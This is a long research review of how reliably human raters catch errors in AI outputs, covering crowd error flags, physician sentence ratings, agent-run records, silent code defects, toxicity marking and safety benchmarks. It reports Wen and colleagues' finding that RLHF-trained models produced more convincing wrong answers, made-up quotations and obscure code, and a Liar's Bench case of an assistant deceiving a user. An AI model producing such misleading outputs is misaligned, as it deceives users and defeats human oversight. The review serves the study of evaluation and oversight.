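This underweighting may mean that the scoring crowd noticed false statements and didn't mind them, or that they never noticed them. The regression can't distinguish the two. The scorers were not asked to check facts, while the flagging crowd was told to use Wikipedia or Google. The regression also relies on the flagging crowd to identify which responses contained errors. If many of their flags were wrong, the real penalty for a false statement would be larger than the estimate.

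There is good reason to doubt that workers' yes-or-no flags report only specific faults. As a test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response to a different request. Workers flagged these responses more often for factual errors and contradictions, although an irrelevant response isn't necessarily false or self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an impression of the whole response first and that this affects their answers about particular errors.

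Checking for errors can also influence the overall scores. The crowd that flagged errors then gave overall scores, and for almost every kind of error those scores followed the flags more closely than the other crowd's scores did. Looking for specific errors first may have made the overall scores more sensitive to them, or it may simply have made people want their answers to be consistent.

### Assertive wording hides errors

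In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses. They gave the model a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if it didn't know the subject, or authoritatively, as if it knew the subject very well. Crowd workers flagged errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of responses with each error, excluding refusals.

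| Tone | False statements: crowd | False statements: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowd | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The researchers found a higher error rate in assertive responses (24.6%) than in cautious ones (12.5%), while the crowd reported fewer errors in assertive responses, at only 2.2%. If every flag was right, which is the best case, the crowd caught about 9% of the false statements in assertive responses and 57% in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are based on only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% is uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

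The researchers were not specialists in sloe gin or product design, so a lack of expert knowledge can't explain much of this gap. Workers needed no outside knowledge to detect that a response misrepresented the request, because the request was on the same page. Lack of time is a more likely explanation. Workers received £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look things up, and readers have less reason to check a claim when its tone is assertive.

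The way Hosking and colleagues combined the flags also lowered the crowd's figures. About four workers judged each response, and the majority answer counted, with a tie counting as half. If each worker independently had a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one of the four would notice it 59% of the time, but majority voting would report it only about 10% of the time. SCARECROW and SNaC keep every worker's marks for this reason. The same rule applied to every tone, so it can't explain why assertive responses did worse.

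Assertiveness also correlated with perceived overall quality (0.68), although better responses may simply sound more confident. If raters do reward confidence for its own sake, a developer would see little sign of it in the errors those same raters flag.

The experiment is strong evidence that lay raters miss many local errors under ordinary conditions, since most false statements are local errors. It can't show what would have happened if the workers had marked passages. Going through each response sentence by sentence might have made the tone matter less.

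### Physicians rating sentences and whole answers

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of sentences with ratings of whole answers, using physicians for both to keep differences in medical knowledge out of the comparison. The study took 100 real patients' questions and collected three answers to each, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience rated the answers, with three rating each answer. They judged the whole answer in one form and, in the other, highlighted sentences one at a time with the rest of the answer visible.

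Each time, the physicians rated how much they agreed that the text was correct, addressed the question and communicated risks. The researchers merged the five options into three before calculating agreement with Randolph's kappa.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that sentence ratings suit factual qualities, while whole-answer ratings suit qualities that depend on context. This resembles the claim about laypeople, but the figure for correctness is much weaker evidence than it looks because the physicians considered nearly everything correct.

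On a scale from 0 to 1, average correctness was about 0.97 for sentences and 0.88 for whole answers. If these averages roughly equal the share of ratings that were "correct", two raters who gave that rating at random at those rates would agree on 94% of the sentences and 79% of the answers. With three options, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one third, so these random raters would get 0.91 for sentences and 0.68 for answers, compared with the physicians' 0.90 and 0.74.

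The rarity of wrong sentences could thus account for the whole increase. The physicians may have agreed well about which sentences were wrong, but we can't tell from this statistic. When they rated six answers again at the end of the study, they repeated their own verdict on correctness 97.2% of the time for whole answers but 86.4% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't suggest that rating sentences makes people more consistent about facts.

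Base rates account for perhaps only half of the drop for relevance, since the same calculation would give random raters 0.40 for sentences and 0.62 for whole answers. The task plausibly explains the rest. Physicians can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence on how an acne drug works is useful background for a patient who asked about pregnancy or a digression. It is easier to judge whether the whole answer dealt with the question. Here people agreed better on a holistic judgement than on a local one, which the claim doesn't predict.

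Unlike people marking errors, the physicians rating sentences didn't have to search, because the researchers chose the sentences for them. They picked six at random from each answer, or used all of them if the answer was shorter. In an answer of ten sentences with one wrong dose, a random six would leave out the wrong sentence 40% of the time. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of only three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, at about half the cost, and they recommend using three. That works for comparing the average quality of systems, but as a safety check on a single ten-sentence answer, it would miss the wrong dose 70% of the time.

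Ratings from the two forms differed most for physicians' answers. Their correctness averaged 0.99 when rated by sentence but 0.78 when rated as whole answers, lower than either model's. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. If so, the sentence ratings are fairer. But a short answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is correct, in which case the whole-answer ratings reflect a fault that no single sentence contains. Without a trusted assessment of each answer, either explanation is possible.

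Communication of risks is the quality closest to the missing pregnancy warning in the methotrexate answer. The physicians agreed poorly on it whether they rated sentences or whole answers, and agreement on sentences fell from 0.43 to 0.27 when the researchers combined each answer's sentence ratings into a single yes or no. Bologna and colleagues point out that the rater has to think about what the answer should have said, and suggest a checklist of risks as one possible remedy.

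These results don't carry over directly to laypeople. Physicians can recognise a wrong dose, so their agreement that a sentence is correct is some evidence that it is, whereas equally close agreement among laypeople wouldn't be. The physicians' poor agreement about risks is more informative about lay raters. Physicians know which risks a drug carries but still couldn't agree on whether an answer had communicated them, and lay raters face the same difficult judgement without that knowledge.

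## Tests with known errors in answers, programs and agent runs

Several research teams have measured raters' accuracy, not just their agreement, by giving them outputs that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. In most of these tests, people gave one verdict on the whole output, but many of the errors were local, such as an invented price or one wrong symbol in a program. The tests therefore show how often people catch local errors when they judge an output as a whole.

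### Answers about long texts, and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge outputs that language models produced before and after training on human feedback (RLHF).

In one task, raters saw a question about a long text, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose. The text averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and raters could read it beside the question. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

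In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could run the program and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model. For one, they used a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on this same task. For the other, they used a reward model built from the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

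| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong output in both cases. The models barely improved at either task.

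The raters judged answers poorly even before the model was trained on verdicts. Their overall error rate, which combines accepted wrong answers with rejected correct ones, was 42.9% at that point. That is slightly higher than the 41.0% of wrong answers they accepted, so they must have rejected at least 43% of the correct answers. (This is approximate, because the 41.0% covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.) Catching 59% of wrong answers while rejecting 43% of correct ones is not much better than guessing. After training, the overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

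Everything the raters needed was in the text, so lack of knowledge can't explain these results. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same texts without a time limit. The raters had three minutes, but reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. They used all three minutes both before and after training. Most of them must have searched the text for a relevant passage or relied on the model's argument.

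### What training changed in the outputs

The time limit and the texts were the same before and after training, so changes in the outputs must have caused the fall in the hit rate. Wen and colleagues looked at the raters' written reasons to find out what had changed.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, a global error that led a rater giving a single verdict to reject it. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were consistent, so raters no longer had this clue, and the mistakes in reasoning were subtler.

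The trained model was also better at inventing evidence. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds, and supported this with made-up quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. Even if the figures had been real, they were about national economies, not publishers' income, so the rater needed no outside knowledge to see the gap. The figures probably had the same effect as the assertive wording in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

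The programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the error in the untrained model's program was in a clearly separate function, and the program failed the rater's first test. The trained model's program had such tangled loops and conditions that the rater gave up on reading it and wrote tests instead. It passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Raters also tended to look first for lines that might read past the end of a list, a common local error, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines.

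The training reward helps explain the programming result. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and raters also relied on easy tests. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues chose the reward for this reason, and it correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The question-answering models were trained without a hand-designed shortcut like this, but their wrong answers also became more convincing. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

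The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their higher error rates. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and training, so the effect was not caused by a few gullible people.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so these hit rates may not apply to current systems. The raters also gave only an overall verdict on each output. Wen and colleagues point out that raters giving more detailed feedback might have been harder to mislead, but they did not test this.

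### Planted mistakes in short answers

Raters should find errors much more easily when they have only about 100 words to read. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used GPT-4 to write answers of about 50 or 100 words to 40 general questions, then checked and edited them by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others were correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes.

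Readers needed little knowledge to find the errors. In an answer about stress, the major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The minor errors were things like an invented expert or a wrong number.

Raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. The 377 crowd workers, all in the United States, had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts", who had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but no particular knowledge of the subjects. They took about two minutes per comparison.

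Wu and Aji did not calculate hit rates. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. If one kind of answer has a rating *d* points above another, its expected score against the other is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Among crowd workers, for example, correct answers had a rating of 1,091 and answers with several major errors had 1,025. The difference is 66 points, so correct answers had an expected score of 59%. The table converts other pairs of ratings in the same way. Answers are about 100 words long unless marked as short.

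| Expected score of | Against | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Correct | Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Several major factual errors | Correct but ungrammatical | 51% | 22% |
| Several major factual errors | Correct but short | 58% | 31% |
| Several minor factual errors | Correct but short | 59% | 49% |

The crowd workers preferred a longer answer with several absurd claims to a short correct one. The experts did not, but they had no preference between a short correct answer and a longer one with several minor errors. Neither group gave much weight to a single minor error. The expert figures are rough because the experts made only 200 of the 5,280 possible comparisons.

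Wu and Aji also had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which helps to show whether the crowd workers missed errors like the ten cups of coffee or just valued the extra detail more. For accuracy, short answers with several major errors got 955 points from crowd workers and short correct answers got 963, so a preference for detail can't fully explain their choices. Either they didn't notice the errors or they weren't reading closely enough for their choices to mean much. Their choices also agreed with the experts' hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08).

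### Records of an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites, filling in forms and running code. The person checking its work usually has a long record of these steps, including text and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that uses a web browser.

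In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed this local error, and none of them reached the correct total.

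Another task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly by omission, because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant section. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was good enough. The remaining task was to order a pizza. The only failure came when a participant believed the agent's record, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed two.

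The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged whether the agent's result was correct.

| Summary | Right verdict on wrong results | Right verdict on correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
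| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

The specification seems to have helped, but the differences could come from the tasks. Each summary came with a different set of tasks, only two with wrong results and one with a correct result. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

Participants who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. They were often right about the plan as a whole but missed a mistake in one of its steps. This is the opposite of what we would expect if non-experts detected local errors more reliably than global ones.

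### A better display that found no more errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshot, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the results in each set were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants could continue, and they could use the web.

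Their verdicts were right 77.1% of the time with the new display and 72.9% with the old one. Each figure is based on 48 verdicts, so the difference is only two verdicts. The averages in the paper also imply how these verdicts divide:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong results with each display (54%), so the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms.

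Participants took 230 seconds on average to catch an error with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A display that makes people more confident when they are wrong, without making them wrong less often, is probably worse than the one it replaces. But there were few participants, so both differences are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero.

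Confidence may have been higher because the marks were based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One said of the agent's search for information, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong", and admitted trusting that the search was complete.

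### Code that passes its tests

Many of these participants complained about the length of the records, but length may not be the only reason the errors were hard to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in very short programs.

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python and used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that combines overlapping bookings for a room. Two were correct. Two had a "blatant" defect that made automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a "silent" defect but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples, and move on once the code passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

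Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). At least four more times, they noticed a defect but did not fix it properly. Counting these, the hit rate is about 45%. The study has no comparable false-alarm rate because participants handed in code rather than a verdict.

The defects were very local. In the booking function, the agent wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which merged a class ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten into a single booking. Only one of 12 people fixed this. In a billing function, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed the error. Participants' average confidence was high in both cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect.

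Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did for each silent defect:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

The table leaves out two defects that participants fixed in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence of the defect was on the screen but the participant did not recognise it.

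Participants readily identified the blatant defects. This comparison is a poor measure of their skill, since they knew from the failed checks that something was wrong and could not continue until the checks passed. But they could find and repair errors once they had a reason to look.

That alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but one of 11 when they had worked on a correct function in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may be exaggerated. It fits the earlier finding that people catch more errors when errors are common.

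After the first three functions, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed at the requirements, though no more frequent.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts also accept errors like these. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with university degrees and teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored them alone. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. They had told the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

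The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and with 10% of the scores that were roughly right. They caught 29% of two-point changes, 41% of three-point changes and 55% of four-point changes. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Even with this low false-alarm rate, many of the experts' objections were mistaken, because they rated far more roughly correct scores (960) than altered ones (312). They raised about 137 justified objections and 96 false alarms.

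These experts had already watched and scored each video themselves, and the researchers had removed errors that would take outside knowledge to find. A layperson checking an unfamiliar answer has neither advantage. But a score for a whole video is partly a matter of opinion, unlike a price, and some experts may have noticed an odd score but chosen the middle of the agreement scale, which did not count as catching it. Experts might therefore catch more than 44% of plain factual errors.

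### Missing knowledge, length and time

The tests differ in too many ways for their hit rates to form a ranking, but the conditions help to separate possible causes.

| What people checked | Knowledge needed | Material | Time | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about a text (Wen and colleagues) | None beyond the text | About 3,700 words | 3 minutes, all used | 30–59% |
| Programs (Wen and colleagues) | Programming | One program | 10 minutes, about 9 used | 52–70% |
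| Agent's results, third study (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Mostly everyday | Long record with screenshots | About 5 minutes, about 4 used | 54% |
| Silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Basic Python | One short function | Until satisfied | About 45% |
| AI judge's scores (Dong and colleagues) | None beyond the video | One video and its scores | – | 44% |

Missing knowledge clearly caused some failures. In one of the teaching videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the background to judge it. Dong and colleagues report that the AI judge caught the error. Among the programmers, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers,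 but the trend is plausible. Even so, the advanced group failed to fix almost half of the defects, and some errors, such as the one about ten cups of coffee a day, take no special training to doubt.

The evidence that length hides errors is weaker than the complaints about long records suggest. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not compare long records with short ones. Wu and Aji varied length only from about 50 words to 100, and the extra words did not hide major errors. Among experts, a correct answer had an expected score of 83% against one with major errors when both were long, and 76% when both were short. Glenberg and colleagues still provide better evidence that length matters, because they planted contradictions in texts of one or three paragraphs and changed only the amount of surrounding text. A long record may well make an invented price harder to find, but people also miss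 local errors in short functions when the defects are silent.

Lack of time best explains why people missed errors in answers about long texts, which they could not have read in three minutes. It explains much less elsewhere, although none of these researchers compared different time limits. Programmers who missed a silent defect stopped after 5.8 minutes on average, while those who fixed one worked for 10.8 minutes. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so the second group may have worked longer because they had found the defect.

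People with time left usually stopped because something had reassured them, such as a passed test, a sensible plan or a green tick. More time would help them only if they used it differently. A programmer who runs the supplied example five more times still won't learn what the program does when one class ends at ten o'clock and another starts at the same time.

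## Judging safety: harmful passages, unsafe plans and deception

Safety ratings often have no definite right answer. Two people can read the same joke with equal care and disagree about whether it is harmful, so low agreement may reflect their values as much as their skill. Researchers mostly measure agreement when studying harmful language, but some tests on dangerous plans and deception have reference answers.

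### Toxic posts and toxic words

The students who rated the TRuST collection agreed about as much on which words were toxic (alpha 0.55) as on whether a post was toxic (0.56). Agreement on words should have been higher if non-experts mark passages more reliably than they judge whole texts. The 0.55 is also within the range of alphas that Atil and colleagues cite for toxicity verdicts in three earlier collections (0.46, 0.51 and 0.64). The students agreed more (0.66) on which social group a post was about, which is closer to a question of fact.

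Crowd workers reached similar agreement. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for which crowd workers marked the toxic parts of about 10,600 online comments that an earlier group of raters had found toxic. Cohen's kappa between pairs of workers averaged 0.61 in a first sample of 35 comments and was always above 0.55 in later samples of up to 1,000.

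*From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, a follow-up by Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), shows how much these figures depend on whether raters judge a comment toxic. Five crowd workers marked 87 comments that at least half of the earlier raters had found toxic. The new workers judged only 51 of them toxic by majority vote.

| Comments | Number | Average kappa for marked characters |
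|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 0.48 |
| Toxic according to most of the five workers | 51 | 0.55 |
| Toxic according to all five | 31 | 0.65 |

Part of this increase follows from the formula. A worker who considers a comment harmless marks nothing, and the kappa between that worker and one who marked a word is 0. The 0.48 therefore mixes disagreement about where the toxic words are with disagreement about whether there are any. The 0.65 is a better measure of agreement on location, but the comments behind it are probably also the most blatant ones.

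Many of the agreed marks were simple insults, which take little understanding of the comment to find. "Stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times in the competition data. A list of toxic words taken from the training comments matched the majority's marks with an F1 of 65%, compared with 71% for the best system in the competition.

Other comments contain no obviously toxic word. In one, the writer is tired of people from Portland moving to California and ruining its culture, and the workers did not agree on any passage to mark. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that about 5,000 of their 11,000 comments had no text marked by a majority of workers. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports much smaller shares for the competition's version, 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments, so it is hard to say how common this is. The workers could tick a box for comments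 that were toxic as a whole, which in effect let them rate the whole comment when they couldn't mark a passage.

Agreement can be better than moderate. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for marking toxic words in Urdu. But this doesn't show that marking has an advantage over holistic rating, because the same raters might agree just as well on whole sentences.

### Conversations with about 100 ratings each

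A reply that looks harmless by itself can be unkind or dangerous in context. For this reason, people in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) read conversations of up to five turns before judging the chatbot's last reply. The writers of these conversations had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers, but they often failed. Experts at the company rated more than 40% of the conversations in the smaller of two sets as benign.

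*SimBench* (2025) reproduces an example in which a chatbot, after some friendly small talk, replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and false claims. No word in the reply is offensive, so a rater who objected to it would have to cite its tone and the conversation before it.

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, but DICES has far more. In its smaller set, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with about 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

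The raters agreed poorly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for the smaller set. That figure seems to include all 123 raters, in which case the 19 careless ones probably lowered it. Aroyo and colleagues also hadn't picked especially divisive conversations, as *PluriHarms* (2026) points out.

The raters' backgrounds and training could explain the gap between 0.24 for conversations and 0.56 for the posts in TRuST, even if context and length had no effect. The TRuST students had gone through three rounds of training together. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* gives an alpha of only 0.27 for a large collection of toxicity ratings by people from many different backgrounds.

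Agreement among raters differed by background, but which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a chance-corrected measure, while White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Both results can be true, because a group that nearly always answers "safe" has a large majority on most conversations even if its members rarely object to the same ones.

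Researchers also describe the influence of raters' backgrounds differently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) states that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, while *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* calls the demographic signal weak. With tens of thousands of ratings, a small difference between groups can be statistically clear and still be a poor predictor of a particular person's rating. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict their labels better than demographics do, but its own analysis finds that culture is also an important factor in two other general safety datasets, DIVE and PRISM.

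### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Whether a developer should try to remove disagreement depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | A rater has to judge the chatbot's reply but labels the user's question as well | Better training and quality control |
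| Unclear rules | A ban on "offensive language" doesn't say whether quoting it in a history lesson is allowed | Clearer rules |
| Different values | Raters understand the reply and the rule but differ about what counts as harm | Deliberation about whose views should count |

The last two overlap, because someone who clarifies the rule about offensive language has to decide whether the lesson is worth the offence, which is a question of values.

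A single set of votes can't show why raters disagree. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters call a reply unsafe. They may have misread it, or they may hold a stricter standard than the other 70. In either case, a random panel of three would split two to one 63% of the time (3 × 0.3 × 0.7) and call the reply unsafe by majority vote 22% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a study of hateful and offensive posts with three raters each.

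Having raters judge several similar replies can help distinguish misreadings from stricter standards, which having 100 raters judge the same reply doesn't do. If each rater has an independent 30% chance of misreading a reply as unsafe, only 9% of them will call two such replies unsafe. If 30% hold a stricter standard, the same 30% will call both unsafe. Researchers can make this comparison in the smaller DICES set because every rater judged every conversation. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that reduces noise in ratings while preserving systematic differences between groups.

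Oesterling and colleagues look for such patterns by building a simple model of each rater. Software checks a text for 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and the model learns which concepts lead that rater to answer "unsafe". The models predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy. On DICES, they revealed systematic differences in what demographic groups prioritised, and cases where raters seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. But because the concepts capture what a text mentions and not how its parts fit together, a rater who consistently objects to a chatbot contradicting itself could appear erratic.

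If raters still disagree after understanding both the text and the rule, training should not remove that disagreement. It would only teach them to report the developer's opinion instead of their own, and the higher agreement would look like higher quality. A single expert's label doesn't settle the disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that mental health experts also disagreed when rating AI safety, and attributed this to their professional frameworks and norms.

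Some persistent disagreements, however, arise because raters know different facts, not because they hold different values. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) notes that when clinicians disagree widely, a few of them may have caught a hazard that the others missed. If only one rater in ten knows that methotrexate can cause birth defects, a majority vote would discard that rater's warning.

### Safety tasks with reference answers

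In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people's verdicts with reference answers. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item received three ratings without AI help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer among the three raters counted as the "committee" verdict. Without help, committee verdicts matched the reference answer on 62.5% of all items.

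The next table gives the accuracy of unassisted raters on the items reserved for testing. The second column shows whether raters could settle each task by finding a dangerous step or checking a fact, or had to judge intent or consistency.

| Dataset | Main demand | What raters decided | Single raters | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Dangerous step | Whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task | 82.9% | 84.7% |
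| FACTS | Fact | The answer to a factual question | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| CulturalBench | Fact | Which of four statements about a culture are true | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | Intent | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Liar's Bench | Intent and consistency | Whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Attune | Preference | Which of two replies a user had preferred | 47.0% | 46.1% |
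| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning | Puzzles about truth-tellers, causes, sarcasm and similar matters | 35.7% | 39.9% |
| Diff-Aware | Law and medicine | When rules or medical sources call for treating groups differently | 37.9% | 37.9% |

People were much better at identifying dangerous steps and judging facts than at detecting deception. Committees answered 46.9% of the yes-or-no questions in Liar's Bench correctly, which is statistically no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in CulturalBench, where a committee had to judge all four statements correctly.

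This pattern resembles what we would expect if non-experts found local errors more easily than global ones. But the raters gave each item a single verdict and never marked passages, so the form of the rating can't explain the differences. People can judge a whole plan well when the danger in it is visible.

The tasks also differ in what they require of the judge. Most adults know which household activities are dangerous, and a web search can answer many factual questions, but judging whether a message is deceptive requires deciding what counts as deception. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 46.6% on Liar's Bench, so the poor result isn't specific to laypeople. The researchers had also chosen datasets that were difficult for a screening model, so the overall 62.5% is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary outputs.

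One item in Liar's Bench shows that people can catch an inconsistency when the conflicting passages are close together. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which made sense only if it assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. Neither message is suspicious alone, but all three unassisted raters recognised the deception in 22 to 50 seconds.

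Some reference answers are questionable. In SafeAgentBench, the robot is supposed to refuse to "slice the potato without guidance", which Shi and colleagues call debatable. They also suspect that a label in SHADE-Arena doesn't record what the raters had to judge. In Attune, the raters didn't see the earlier conversation as the original user had, so raters whose preferences differed from the user's weren't necessarily wrong.

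### How well people recognised unsafe plans

The best result was on SafeAgentBench tasks that spelled out unsafe plans in detail, where unassisted committees correctly refused 89.7%. That is a high rate for people with no special training, but only 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings for this dataset, about 175 each. A few unusually careful or suspicious raters could have changed the result noticeably.

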